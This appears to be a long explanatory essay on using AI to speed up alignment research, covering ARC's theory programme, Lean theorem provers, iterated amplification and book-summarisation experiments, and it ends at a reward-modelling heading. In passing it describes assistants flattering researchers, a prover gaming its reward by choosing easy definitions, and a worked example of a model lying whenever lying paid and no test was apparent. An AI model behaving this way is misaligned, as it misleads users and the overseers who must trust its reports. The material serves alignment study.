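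A researcher using this approach writes a few lines and asks the model for several continuations. The researcher then directs the argument by picking or editing a promising one, and repeats the process from there. Janus preferred models without RLHF for this because they produce more varied text.

This reduces the authorship problem, because the person asks for a few useful lines at a time rather than a superb treatise. But the model's continuations still influence the direction the person takes next. The person also limits how fast the work can go. If half the time on a project goes into the researcher's own thinking, instant help with everything else can at most double the project's speed.

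Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical philosophy of AI safety, tried using chat assistants for his research and found them nearly useless. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), he reported that they agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and repeated his points without adding insights or useful criticism. Their attempts at structured reasoning were usually wrong and "based more on vibes than logic". Claude also kept suggesting Constitutional AI, one of Anthropic's training methods, as the answer to whatever alignment problem he raised.

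The same models helped him with programming. Their code was often bad at first, but he could keep pointing out problems until it worked. The difference from theoretical work puzzled him, because both activities turn informal ideas into formal ones. One likely reason is that a programmer can run the code after each correction, while a theorist has to find the next error by thinking.

Demski had no systematic experiments, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude older than Claude 3, though Claude 3 seemed somewhat better. Since language models help beginners more than experts, he also suggested that they may have helped him more with programming than with safety research because he was less skilled at programming.

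He recommended pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. A researcher could highlight a bad passage, choose or write a correction, and preview how the model would behave after learning from it. He wanted these researchers to have their own approach to alignment, because if everyone's approach is to use AI to speed up alignment research, nobody is doing the research that AI is supposed to speed up.

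### Tests of conceptual reasoning

Researchers have since started to test these abilities more systematically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark from Redwood Research called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). The benchmark contains 560 positions in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. The model being tested rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'.

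The benchmark has raters judge individual arguments rather than decide which position is right. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an earlier version, argues that judging an argument in context is easier than judging the final conclusion. Raters consider, for example, whether a criticism is correct, how strongly it would count against the position if it were, and whether it attacks a central part of the position.

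Newer models generally do better at this kind of task. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) found that GPT-5 ranked above GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 above Claude Opus 3. Larger models also generally beat smaller ones of the same generation. These results were not certain in advance, since models learn from bad philosophy as well as good, and safety training might discourage them from questioning widely accepted ideas. In one failure the paper describes, a model gave undeserved praise to what it called a "focused, devastating critique". Worked examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some such failures but not all.

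These results suggest that the models Demski complained about are out of date, but his complaint may still apply to newer ones. The LMCA score would not detect a general tendency to flatter, because a model that overrated every argument by the same amount could still get a perfect correlation. Rating someone else's criticism is also easier than writing good criticism.

*The Counterexample Game* (2026) tested models on something closer to a theorist's work. One player defines a concept, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. Over repeated rounds, the models' definitions became longer and less natural, and parts of them started to go in loops. This would be a serious weakness in a model asked to define scheming, for example, because a definition with a new exception for every counterexample gives an evaluator little idea of what to look for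 in the next model.

### What to train on

These abilities are harder to improve because developers lack a reliable signal to reward. Neither an experiment nor a proof can settle whether a conceptual argument is good. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests building benchmarks for conceptual research and finding ways to get more signal from existing work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith hopes that automating empirical work first will make it possible to automate conceptual work.

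Expert ratings are the most obvious substitute. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* asks whether LMCA's ratings can also be used to improve models. There are not many ratings to learn from, and they represent few people. There are only 679 more ratings than arguments, so at least 782 of the 1,461 arguments have only one rating. In the earlier version, Emery Cooper rated the vast majority of the data, and colleagues then checked her ratings. Her care probably makes the ratings more consistent, but a model trained on them would partly learn her judgement, including any mistakes that her colleagues share.

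The history of philosophy might provide a more independent test. Developers could train a model only on text from before a famous refutation and see whether it finds the flaw by itself. This would at least reward a model for finding flaws that experts of the time had missed, though only those that later experts agreed were real.

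## Alignment mathematics and AI theorem provers

Mathematics has a reliable feedback signal that conceptual argument lacks, because computers can check formal proofs. AI systems have also become very good at mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. How much this helps alignment depends on how much of alignment people can express as mathematical statements to prove.

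### From a vault to a theorem

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, published a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action with the best-looking video. If one action lets a thief take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens, the predicted video will look fine, even though the AI system may have worked out that the diamond will be gone.

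People would therefore like to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions using the AI system's knowledge. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. An honest reporter scores perfectly on those cases, but so does a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the video fools people, and people have no correct labels for those cases. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the honest reporter.

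The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards explaining why a network behaves as it does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme in 2026, describes a plan in which ARC would track structure as it forms during a model's training, use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

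Ordinary testing can't produce such an estimate if catastrophes are rare. If one input in a trillion would lead a model to cause a catastrophe, a developer who tests a billion inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen. ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, which are derived from the model's weights without assuming that the model behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones.

ARC's researcher illustrates this with prime numbers. Every whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) gets a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it gets −1. The task is to estimate the average of these values. If someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1, those 1,000 values add up to 40.

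- The sampling estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04. It assumes that the other billion numbers resemble the 1,000.
- The mechanistic estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. It presumes that the two values are equally common and that one number's value is no guide to another's, so the unchecked numbers contribute zero.

The true average is very close to zero, so the second method does better here. This method is a heuristic argument, a quantitative estimate based on plausible assumptions without a full proof. It could be very inaccurate if those assumptions were wrong. ARC is betting that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a reason that someone could add to the estimator as advice.

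ARC's working conjecture for neural networks, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that type. ARC has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, that estimates the average output with less computation than sampling. But trained networks are far from random, so ARC also needs a theory of the structure that training adds.

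### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) draws its belief that this structure always exists from a principle of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would be sure there was a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about circuits.

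Take a circuit C that turns a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits. It is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

1. for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
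2. for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that scrambles its inputs at random. If n is 10, about a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should therefore do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10^445. For general n, the probability is about e^(−2^n). Yet some circuits have the property, such as the one that flips every bit, and the advice for that circuit could state that it does this. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that short advice can convey.

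The advice is evidence for P but need not be a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. ARC expects V to accept such circuits based on that structure alone, even though most of them lack P. If V could never accept a circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

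A proof would support ARC's belief that neural networks are explainable. A trained network is also a kind of coincidence, since its error is far lower than a random network's. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose confidence in its approach and change direction. A working V would also be a step towards a formal language for heuristic arguments. But a proof that good advice exists would not show how to find it, and results about circuits would still have to carry over to trained networks.

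ARC also thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. AI theorem provers might help people find a promising V or refute the conjecture, but they may never be able to prove it. They could still prove related results. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a follow-up from March 2025, shows that under one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

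### A theorem about random networks

To state a similar conjecture about neural networks, ARC needs random networks that behave enough like random functions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) identifies which ones do.

Each neuron in a network adds up its inputs and applies an activation function σ to the total. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, with a natural choice of settings, very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs (E[σ(z)] = 0 for z drawn from N(0, 1)).

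ReLU fails this test. It replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive (1/√(2π), or about 0.40), which makes unrelated inputs look alike. In a standard calculation for wide networks, two unrelated inputs with a cosine similarity of 0 reach about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two. A similarity of 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU's output removes the effect. Tanh needs no correction because it is symmetrical around zero.

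The theorem matters because a pattern in a plain ReLU network's outputs could come from this shared average. The same pattern would be much more surprising in a network with a zero-mean function, so Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a setting for ARC's conjecture. An AI system could plausibly have proved the theorem, but somebody first had to see that near-independence was the property worth asking about.

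### Proofs as a training signal

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. An automated prover could use it as follows:

1. A person or a model writes the definitions and the statement in Lean.
2. A model writes a proof.
3. Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, checks every step against the axioms and either accepts the proof or returns an error.
4. The model uses the error to try again. During training, the developers also reward the model for each accepted proof.

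No person has to judge the proofs, so training can continue through any number of attempts. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early prover for Lean that learned to solve high-school competition problems.

Lean has had bugs. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean accepts almost none of the convincing but wrong proposals in the earlier calculation, so nearly everything it accepts is correct, however rarely the model succeeds.

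Even a low success rate is useful when Lean checks the proofs, because failed attempts use computing power rather than a human referee's time. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran such agents on open problems. Their best agent solved nine of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them solved the same Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

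Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take people a lot of work, but this is changing. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people were still helping to formalise the proofs its model had found in August 2026. A month later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model found the solution in about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

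### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Lean checks that a statement follows from the axioms and definitions. It does not check whether the definitions describe what anyone cares about. Suppose someone formalises the vault like this:

- **Definition:** the vault is safe at time t if the camera shows the diamond at time t.
- **Assumption:** from time 1 onwards, a photograph of the diamond covers the lens.
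- **Theorem:** the vault is safe at every time from 1 onwards.

The proof takes one line, and Lean would accept it even though the diamond may be gone. A better definition would refer to the diamond's location, but that requires a mathematical model of the vault that includes the location and everything a thief might do. If an AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, and training rewards every accepted proof, it could learn to choose definitions that make the theorem easy to prove.

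ARC's researchers made a subtler mistake of this kind. In their first version of the no-coincidence conjecture, the surprising property was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. They realised that V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it got a 1 every time. V would need no advice, so the conjecture could be true even if the circuits' behaviour had no explanation. Random circuits of this sort are also often constant, so always outputting 1 is not surprising.

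A theorem prover might have proved some repaired form of the conjecture's first version, and ARC would have learned nothing about explanations from the proof. The researchers rejected that first version because they knew what the conjecture was for. They still think the current version is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was originally designed to require an AI system to supply a checkable proof that its actions meet a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. People would still have to trust the specification and the model, but not the system that wrote the proof.

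### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. Only some of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, so the collection is a good illustration of what formal checking can and can't settle. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

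Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results had a complete Lean certificate. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the results cover about 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

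That comparison can be quick. One manuscript took 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for cheating. A number theorist can read the nine lines and rely on Lean to check the proof. Alignment has no such library, so a theorem about deception would need its own formal definition of deception, and a reviewer would spend most of their effort examining that definition.

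The results without Lean proofs are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. More errors could spread in the same way. For example, one 62-page manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions, and it relies on two results from the same release that nobody had confirmed by October 10.

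In late November the share with Lean proofs was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Sutherland would treat this as unverified until other people could use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

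Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Number theorists have had centuries to agree on which questions matter, yet an expert still set aside three-quarters of the papers. Alignment theorists agree on much less, so they would probably have to set aside more.

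### Proofs that nobody can read

The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 20 is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found it with Claude, published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. Hindustan Times reported that the organisation that develops Lean checked the proof and announced "full confidence" in it. Mathematicians now have excellent evidence that the hypothesis is true, but they understand very little about why.

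For most alignment research, this would be a serious drawback. People who want to know what scheming is, for example, need an answer they can understand. ARC is an exception because it wants algorithms, rather than people, to use its explanations of neural networks to estimate risks or detect anomalies. Even a huge, unreadable explanation might therefore be useful to ARC if an algorithm could use it efficiently.

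The proof also bears on ARC's prime-number example. The mechanistic estimate relies on two assumptions. One of them, that different numbers' values are unrelated, had no proof, but ARC's researcher noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so AI has apparently now justified it. The estimate doesn't change, because ARC had chosen to rely on the assumption without waiting for a proof.

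Results closer to ARC's field may matter more. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic separately presented proofs on VP versus VNP, a basic question about which calculations are hard. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who worked with Dunbar on random networks, now thinks for the first time that a solution to P versus NP could be approaching.

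In December, outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that a proof by OpenAI's model also settled a harder problem than intended, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*. The harder problem concerned the minimum complexity of Boolean circuits, the objects in ARC's conjecture. Although the model could evidently produce the proof, people had to recognise its significance.

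### Proofs or definitions

AI theorem provers should speed up alignment theory enormously if proofs were the slow part, but they will help much less if the hard part was always choosing the definitions. An ARC researcher's account shows that ARC's programme includes both kinds of work.

| Part of ARC's programme | State in 2026 | Is there something to prove? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks | A working algorithm for multilayer perceptrons; other types to follow | Yes |
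| Estimates for real-world inputs | Little work so far, but a series of bounded technical questions | Mostly |
| Turning structure into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands | Not yet |
| Detecting good results produced for the wrong reasons | No well-defined conjecture | No |
| Choosing what to align a model to | Little recent work | No |

The first row supports the optimists. ARC's researcher calls this work extremely parallelisable and suggests giving each type of network to a different group of academics. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on the approach, so even a modest supply of AI mathematicians could make a big difference. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025, tries to increase the number of people working on alignment by paying outside researchers, including theorists.

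*Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that the limits are now practical and that researchers need better tools for writing specifications and getting proofs out of models, as well as institutions that can turn money into useful results. According to the post, almost nobody was building ways to turn large amounts of computing power into safety-relevant mathematics.

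Using AI for proofs also requires less trust than using it for most other research. A model with a hidden aim can't get Lean to accept a false lemma unless there is a bug, and it can't substitute an easier theorem if people write the statement. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, considers it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before AI systems could act with broad autonomy in the real world.

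Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the more worrying conclusion that the Riemann proof's methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. His reaction is reproduced by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. It would add to the worry, described earlier, that AI will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

A commenter on the May post thinks definitions are the bottleneck, because reducing a problem to well-defined mathematics is usually most of the way to solving it and nobody knows how to do this systematically. A contributor to *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* similarly thinks alignment is more a philosophical and conceptual problem than a mathematical one. Mathematicians describe something similar in their own work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis writes that the real innovation in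 his best preprint was the language that made its theorem possible, especially two definitions. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt doubts that finding a lemma in a paper quickly speeds up research much if coming up with a good idea still takes as long as before.

The table mostly supports this second view. Detecting good results produced for the wrong reasons is the part closest to the original vault problem. ARC's researcher says it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting high scores in ways the developers did not intend), but he can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Even "mechanistic" has no clear definition yet, although *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, suggests that the matching sampling principle might eventually provide one.

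Faster proofs could still help people find better definitions. ARC's researcher reports that progress on concrete technical problems has clarified the larger philosophical picture, which has led to further technical progress. A prover could also test a proposed definition by looking for a trivial way to satisfy it, such as the sampling trick that defeated ARC's first conjecture about circuits. ARC accepts that a cleverer trick may defeat the current version, in which case it would want to revise the conjecture. Searching for such a trick is a well-defined task for an AI system, but revising the conjecture would still require knowing what it was meant to capture.

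## Iterated amplification

A computer can check a formal proof that no person could follow, but it can't check whether an experiment shows that a model is honest. A model trained on human answers to such questions would probably learn to answer them only about as well as the people who taught it. Iterated amplification tries to get past this limit by having copies of the model in training assist the human teacher.

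The method comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). One example in the paper is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can judge the designs well at a glance, and seeing how each one worked out would take about ten years. But a person could choose better if assistants first estimated what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly.

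### The loop

Let H be the human and Xₙ the model after n rounds of training.

1. Choose a broad set of questions and a starting model X₀.
2. Draw a question Q from the set.
3. H writes a subquestion, and a copy of Xₙ answers it. H reads the answer and writes the next subquestion, up to a fixed number.
4. H uses these answers to write an answer A to the original question Q.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, train the model to give A directly when it receives Q. This produces Xₙ₊₁.
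6. Go back to step 2 with Xₙ₊₁ as the assistant.

Steps 2 to 4 are the amplification, because H and several copies of Xₙ should answer better together than Xₙ does alone. Step 5, called distillation, trains a single model to give the team's answers more quickly. In practice, Christiano and colleagues ran the steps in parallel. They also trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so H did not have to take part in every example.

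The model learns only from how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies, without being given correct answers from outside, so it should pick up H's values along with the ability to answer. Each round can be very inefficient, because the next model still has something to learn even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a safeguard in which H and the copies also inspect the model whenever it changes during training, because the model could imitate the team's answers while pursuing some other aim.

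### One question, two rounds

Suppose researchers gave a model 200 tasks and asked after each one whether it had finished. The model lied four times. H must now answer "Does this experiment show that the model is honest?"

| Subquestion | Round 1, with X₀ | Round 2, with X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the model lie? | 4 times in 200 | 4 times in 200 |
| How often would a lie have raised its score? | 50 times | 50 times |
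| Could it have recognised the test? | No, the prompts never mention a test | Yes, 46 of those 50 prompts name the same made-up company |
| Did it lie in the other four? | Not asked | Yes, in all four |
| **H's answer** | Yes, it is mostly honest | No, it lied whenever lying paid and the company's name was missing |

X₀ answered the third subquestion badly because it looked only for the word "test". Between the rounds, H also worked on that subquestion separately, splitting it into smaller ones, such as whether any odd detail appeared in many prompts. X₁ learned to give the resulting better answers directly. In round 2, H still splits the main question only once, but benefits from two levels of splitting.

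The training questions therefore have to include both the questions people care about and the subquestions H will ask. H also has to think to ask whether the model recognised the test. Extra copies would not help if H never thought of that question, a difficulty Wentworth illustrated with the ignorant client.

### HCH

With more rounds, the model's answers should approach those of a large tree of people. Christiano described the ideal version in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), and HCH is short for the title. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so Hugh consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano considered this the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment".

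A version with a limited number of levels is easier to define. HCH₀ is Hugh working alone, and HCHₙ₊₁ is Hugh with access to HCHₙ. If training were perfect, each round of the loop would add one level. If every person asks five subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the first person contains about 12.2 million people. If each works for one hour, together they do about 6,100 years of full-time work.

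A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a tree with no bottom level may not have a single answer. For example, if Hugh always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer fits the definition.

Such a tree for alignment research would start with a question like "How can we train the next model so that it does not scheme?" People would split the question until each part took an hour or less, such as reading one transcript or looking for a flaw in one argument. Nobody would need to understand the whole project. This is attractive because every judgement in the tree is one that a trusted person would make, yet the tree could do far more work than that person.

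The tree is only useful if many short pieces of thinking can replace years of thinking by one expert. Researchers call this approach factored cognition. Christiano did not know whether practical versions of HCH could be as capable as the models inside them. He guessed that a version trained by reinforcement learning probably could, but that one trained to predict human answers, which is closer to the loop above, probably could not.

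### Tests with algorithms and people

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five computing problems. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after, say, 13 shuffles. H can ask where the item is after six shuffles, ask where an item starting there would be after another six, and then look up where the last shuffle moves it. The model first learns to answer for two or three shuffles, which H can work out by looking up single shuffles. It then uses those answers to learn to answer for larger numbers of shuffles.

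The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

These results show that the training can work when there are good ways to split the question. A hand-written program played the part of H, so the results don't show that people can find such ways. The problems also had known answers, which let the researchers measure success but made amplification unnecessary.

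Early tests with people were less encouraging. In a relay experiment in autumn 2018, 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming problems for ten minutes each, then passed their notes and code to someone new. They solved four of the 40 problems they started. On one problem, 41 people took turns and none of them fixed a mistake in one line of the code. The volunteers had little practice, and many of the relays were short, so better-trained teams might have solved more.

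The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review then rated each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

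Ought analysed 49 claims, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the arguments had two levels, the best scoring rule accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed a lot. Under another rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with 49% of all the claims.

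The judges were particularly bad at noticing missing evidence. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed, and this weakness contributed to eight of those errors. The steps of one argument seemed to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world, when the reviewer was actually glad about its artistic approach to history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Someone who checks an alignment experiment one step at a time could overlook a missing control group in the same way.

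### Summarising books

OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A program cut each book into short passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They compared each attempt only with the text the model had received for that step, so they did not have to read the book. Collecting the same feedback without decomposition would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

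For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on more than 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's average was much lower than the human average.

The summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the individual steps, because mistakes in early summaries carried over into later ones. Someone judging a later step couldn't see such a mistake, since it was already in the text they were comparing against. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and wrote that someone had asked for her hand in marriage.

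Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would lose details that seem unimportant until later, such as clues in a mystery, and themes that build up through many small hints, each of which may be too minor to include in a chapter summary. Current models could avoid some of these mistakes by reading a whole novel at once. But an alignment researcher may need to learn about a model from thousands of transcripts, and summaries of those transcripts could miss a pattern of slight evasions in the same way.

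The experiment tested amplification more than distillation, because the researchers never trained a single model to summarise a book in one step. Training on all the levels was also difficult. It worked about as well as training only on the beginning of each book, and the last model trained on all the levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

### Getting a hundred steps right

If a task has 100 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a reviewer catches 90% of the wrong answers, never rejects a right one, and has each rejected step redone, the chance of success rises to about 90%. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong answers, it rises to about 60%.

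Voting can do even better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the winning answer is right with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For a task with 100 steps, this gives:

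| Chance that one vote is right | No voting | Lead of two votes | Lead of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 76% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 29% | 87% |

In the first row, a lead of two takes only about 2.04 votes per step on average, so it roughly doubles the cost.

Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. They required a lead of three votes and threw away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were often wrong. The system made every move correctly. If one vote in 1,000 were wrong, the chance of getting every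 move right would be almost zero without voting, about 35% with a lead of two, and 99.9% with a lead of three.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the right answer is the most common one at every step. This was close to true for the puzzle. When the team ran 10,000 sample moves twice, no move was wrong both times. But suppose one of 100 steps contains a trap, and the model gets that step right only 30% of the time. Without voting, the whole task succeeds about 11% of the time. With a lead of five votes, this falls to about 1.4%, because voting reliably picks the wrong answer at that step.

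The puzzle was also unusually well suited to this method. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Correct votes were identical, so a program could count them, whereas two good criticisms of an experiment may share almost no words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide which answers mean the same thing. They also had agents work out for themselves how to split up multiplications of large numbers, with promising early results.

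A single mistake does not always ruin a research result, and a good way of splitting a question can include checks for mistakes. In one of the 2018 tasks, H had to find the distance between two points in a network. If the model suggested a first step that was not connected to the starting point, H rejected it and recorded that there was no reliable answer. Someone answering a question in the tree could similarly ask for the same fact in two ways and investigate any disagreement.

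### What splitting can lose

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment from the same year that is directly relevant to the honesty example. Handing out subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The answers to the subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Voting would not have fixed this, because the answers could all be correct and still leave out what the evaluator needed to know.

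People could try to prevent this by including the original question with each subtask. But Meyerson and colleagues see a safety advantage in giving each agent as little information as possible, because developers can then audit each agent more easily and agents have less chance to work together on something harmful. However, an agent that sees only one paragraph is also unlikely to notice if someone else is planning harm.

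A persuasive mistake can also spread through a large tree. If one person in 100,000 wrote an answer that was wrong but very convincing, the tree of 12.2 million people would contain about 122 such answers. The people above them would tend to pass on the most convincing answers, even if everyone was honest. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of a model trained only to answer their own questions should have fewer conflicts of interest than people in a company. This removes one reason for copies to mislead each other, but a copy can still believe a bad argument and pass it on.

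The most basic objection is that some insights may not split into parts. It is hard to say, for example, which one-hour subquestions would have led Dunbar and Aaronson to study near-independence in random networks. People divide many kinds of work in factories and markets, but solving alignment this way would require dividing every necessary part of it, and one indivisible part might stop the project.

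Christiano and colleagues reply that human organisations often do much better than individuals, and that the copies can work one after another on problems that are hard to work on in parallel. The trained model also doesn't have to work the way the team does. It may learn to treat the problem as a whole, as long as the team's answers are good enough to learn from. This helps if splitting the problem only slows the team down, but not if the team never finds the insight it needs.

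Debate and recursive reward modelling also use decomposition. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and pick out the part that a human should check. Recursive reward modelling uses AI help to judge a model's work rather than to produce answers for the model to imitate. Each worker in the tree could also get a month instead of an hour. That would leave room for more insights, but a month of research is expensive to collect as a training example and hard for anyone else to check, and splitting the work was supposed to solve both problems.

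## Reward models and AI critics

In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate answers that people put together with its help. Reward modelling requires less work from people, because they only judge answers the model has produced. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a general approach to alignment, based on the assumption discussed earlier that good work is easier to recognise than to produce.

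### Learning from one comparison

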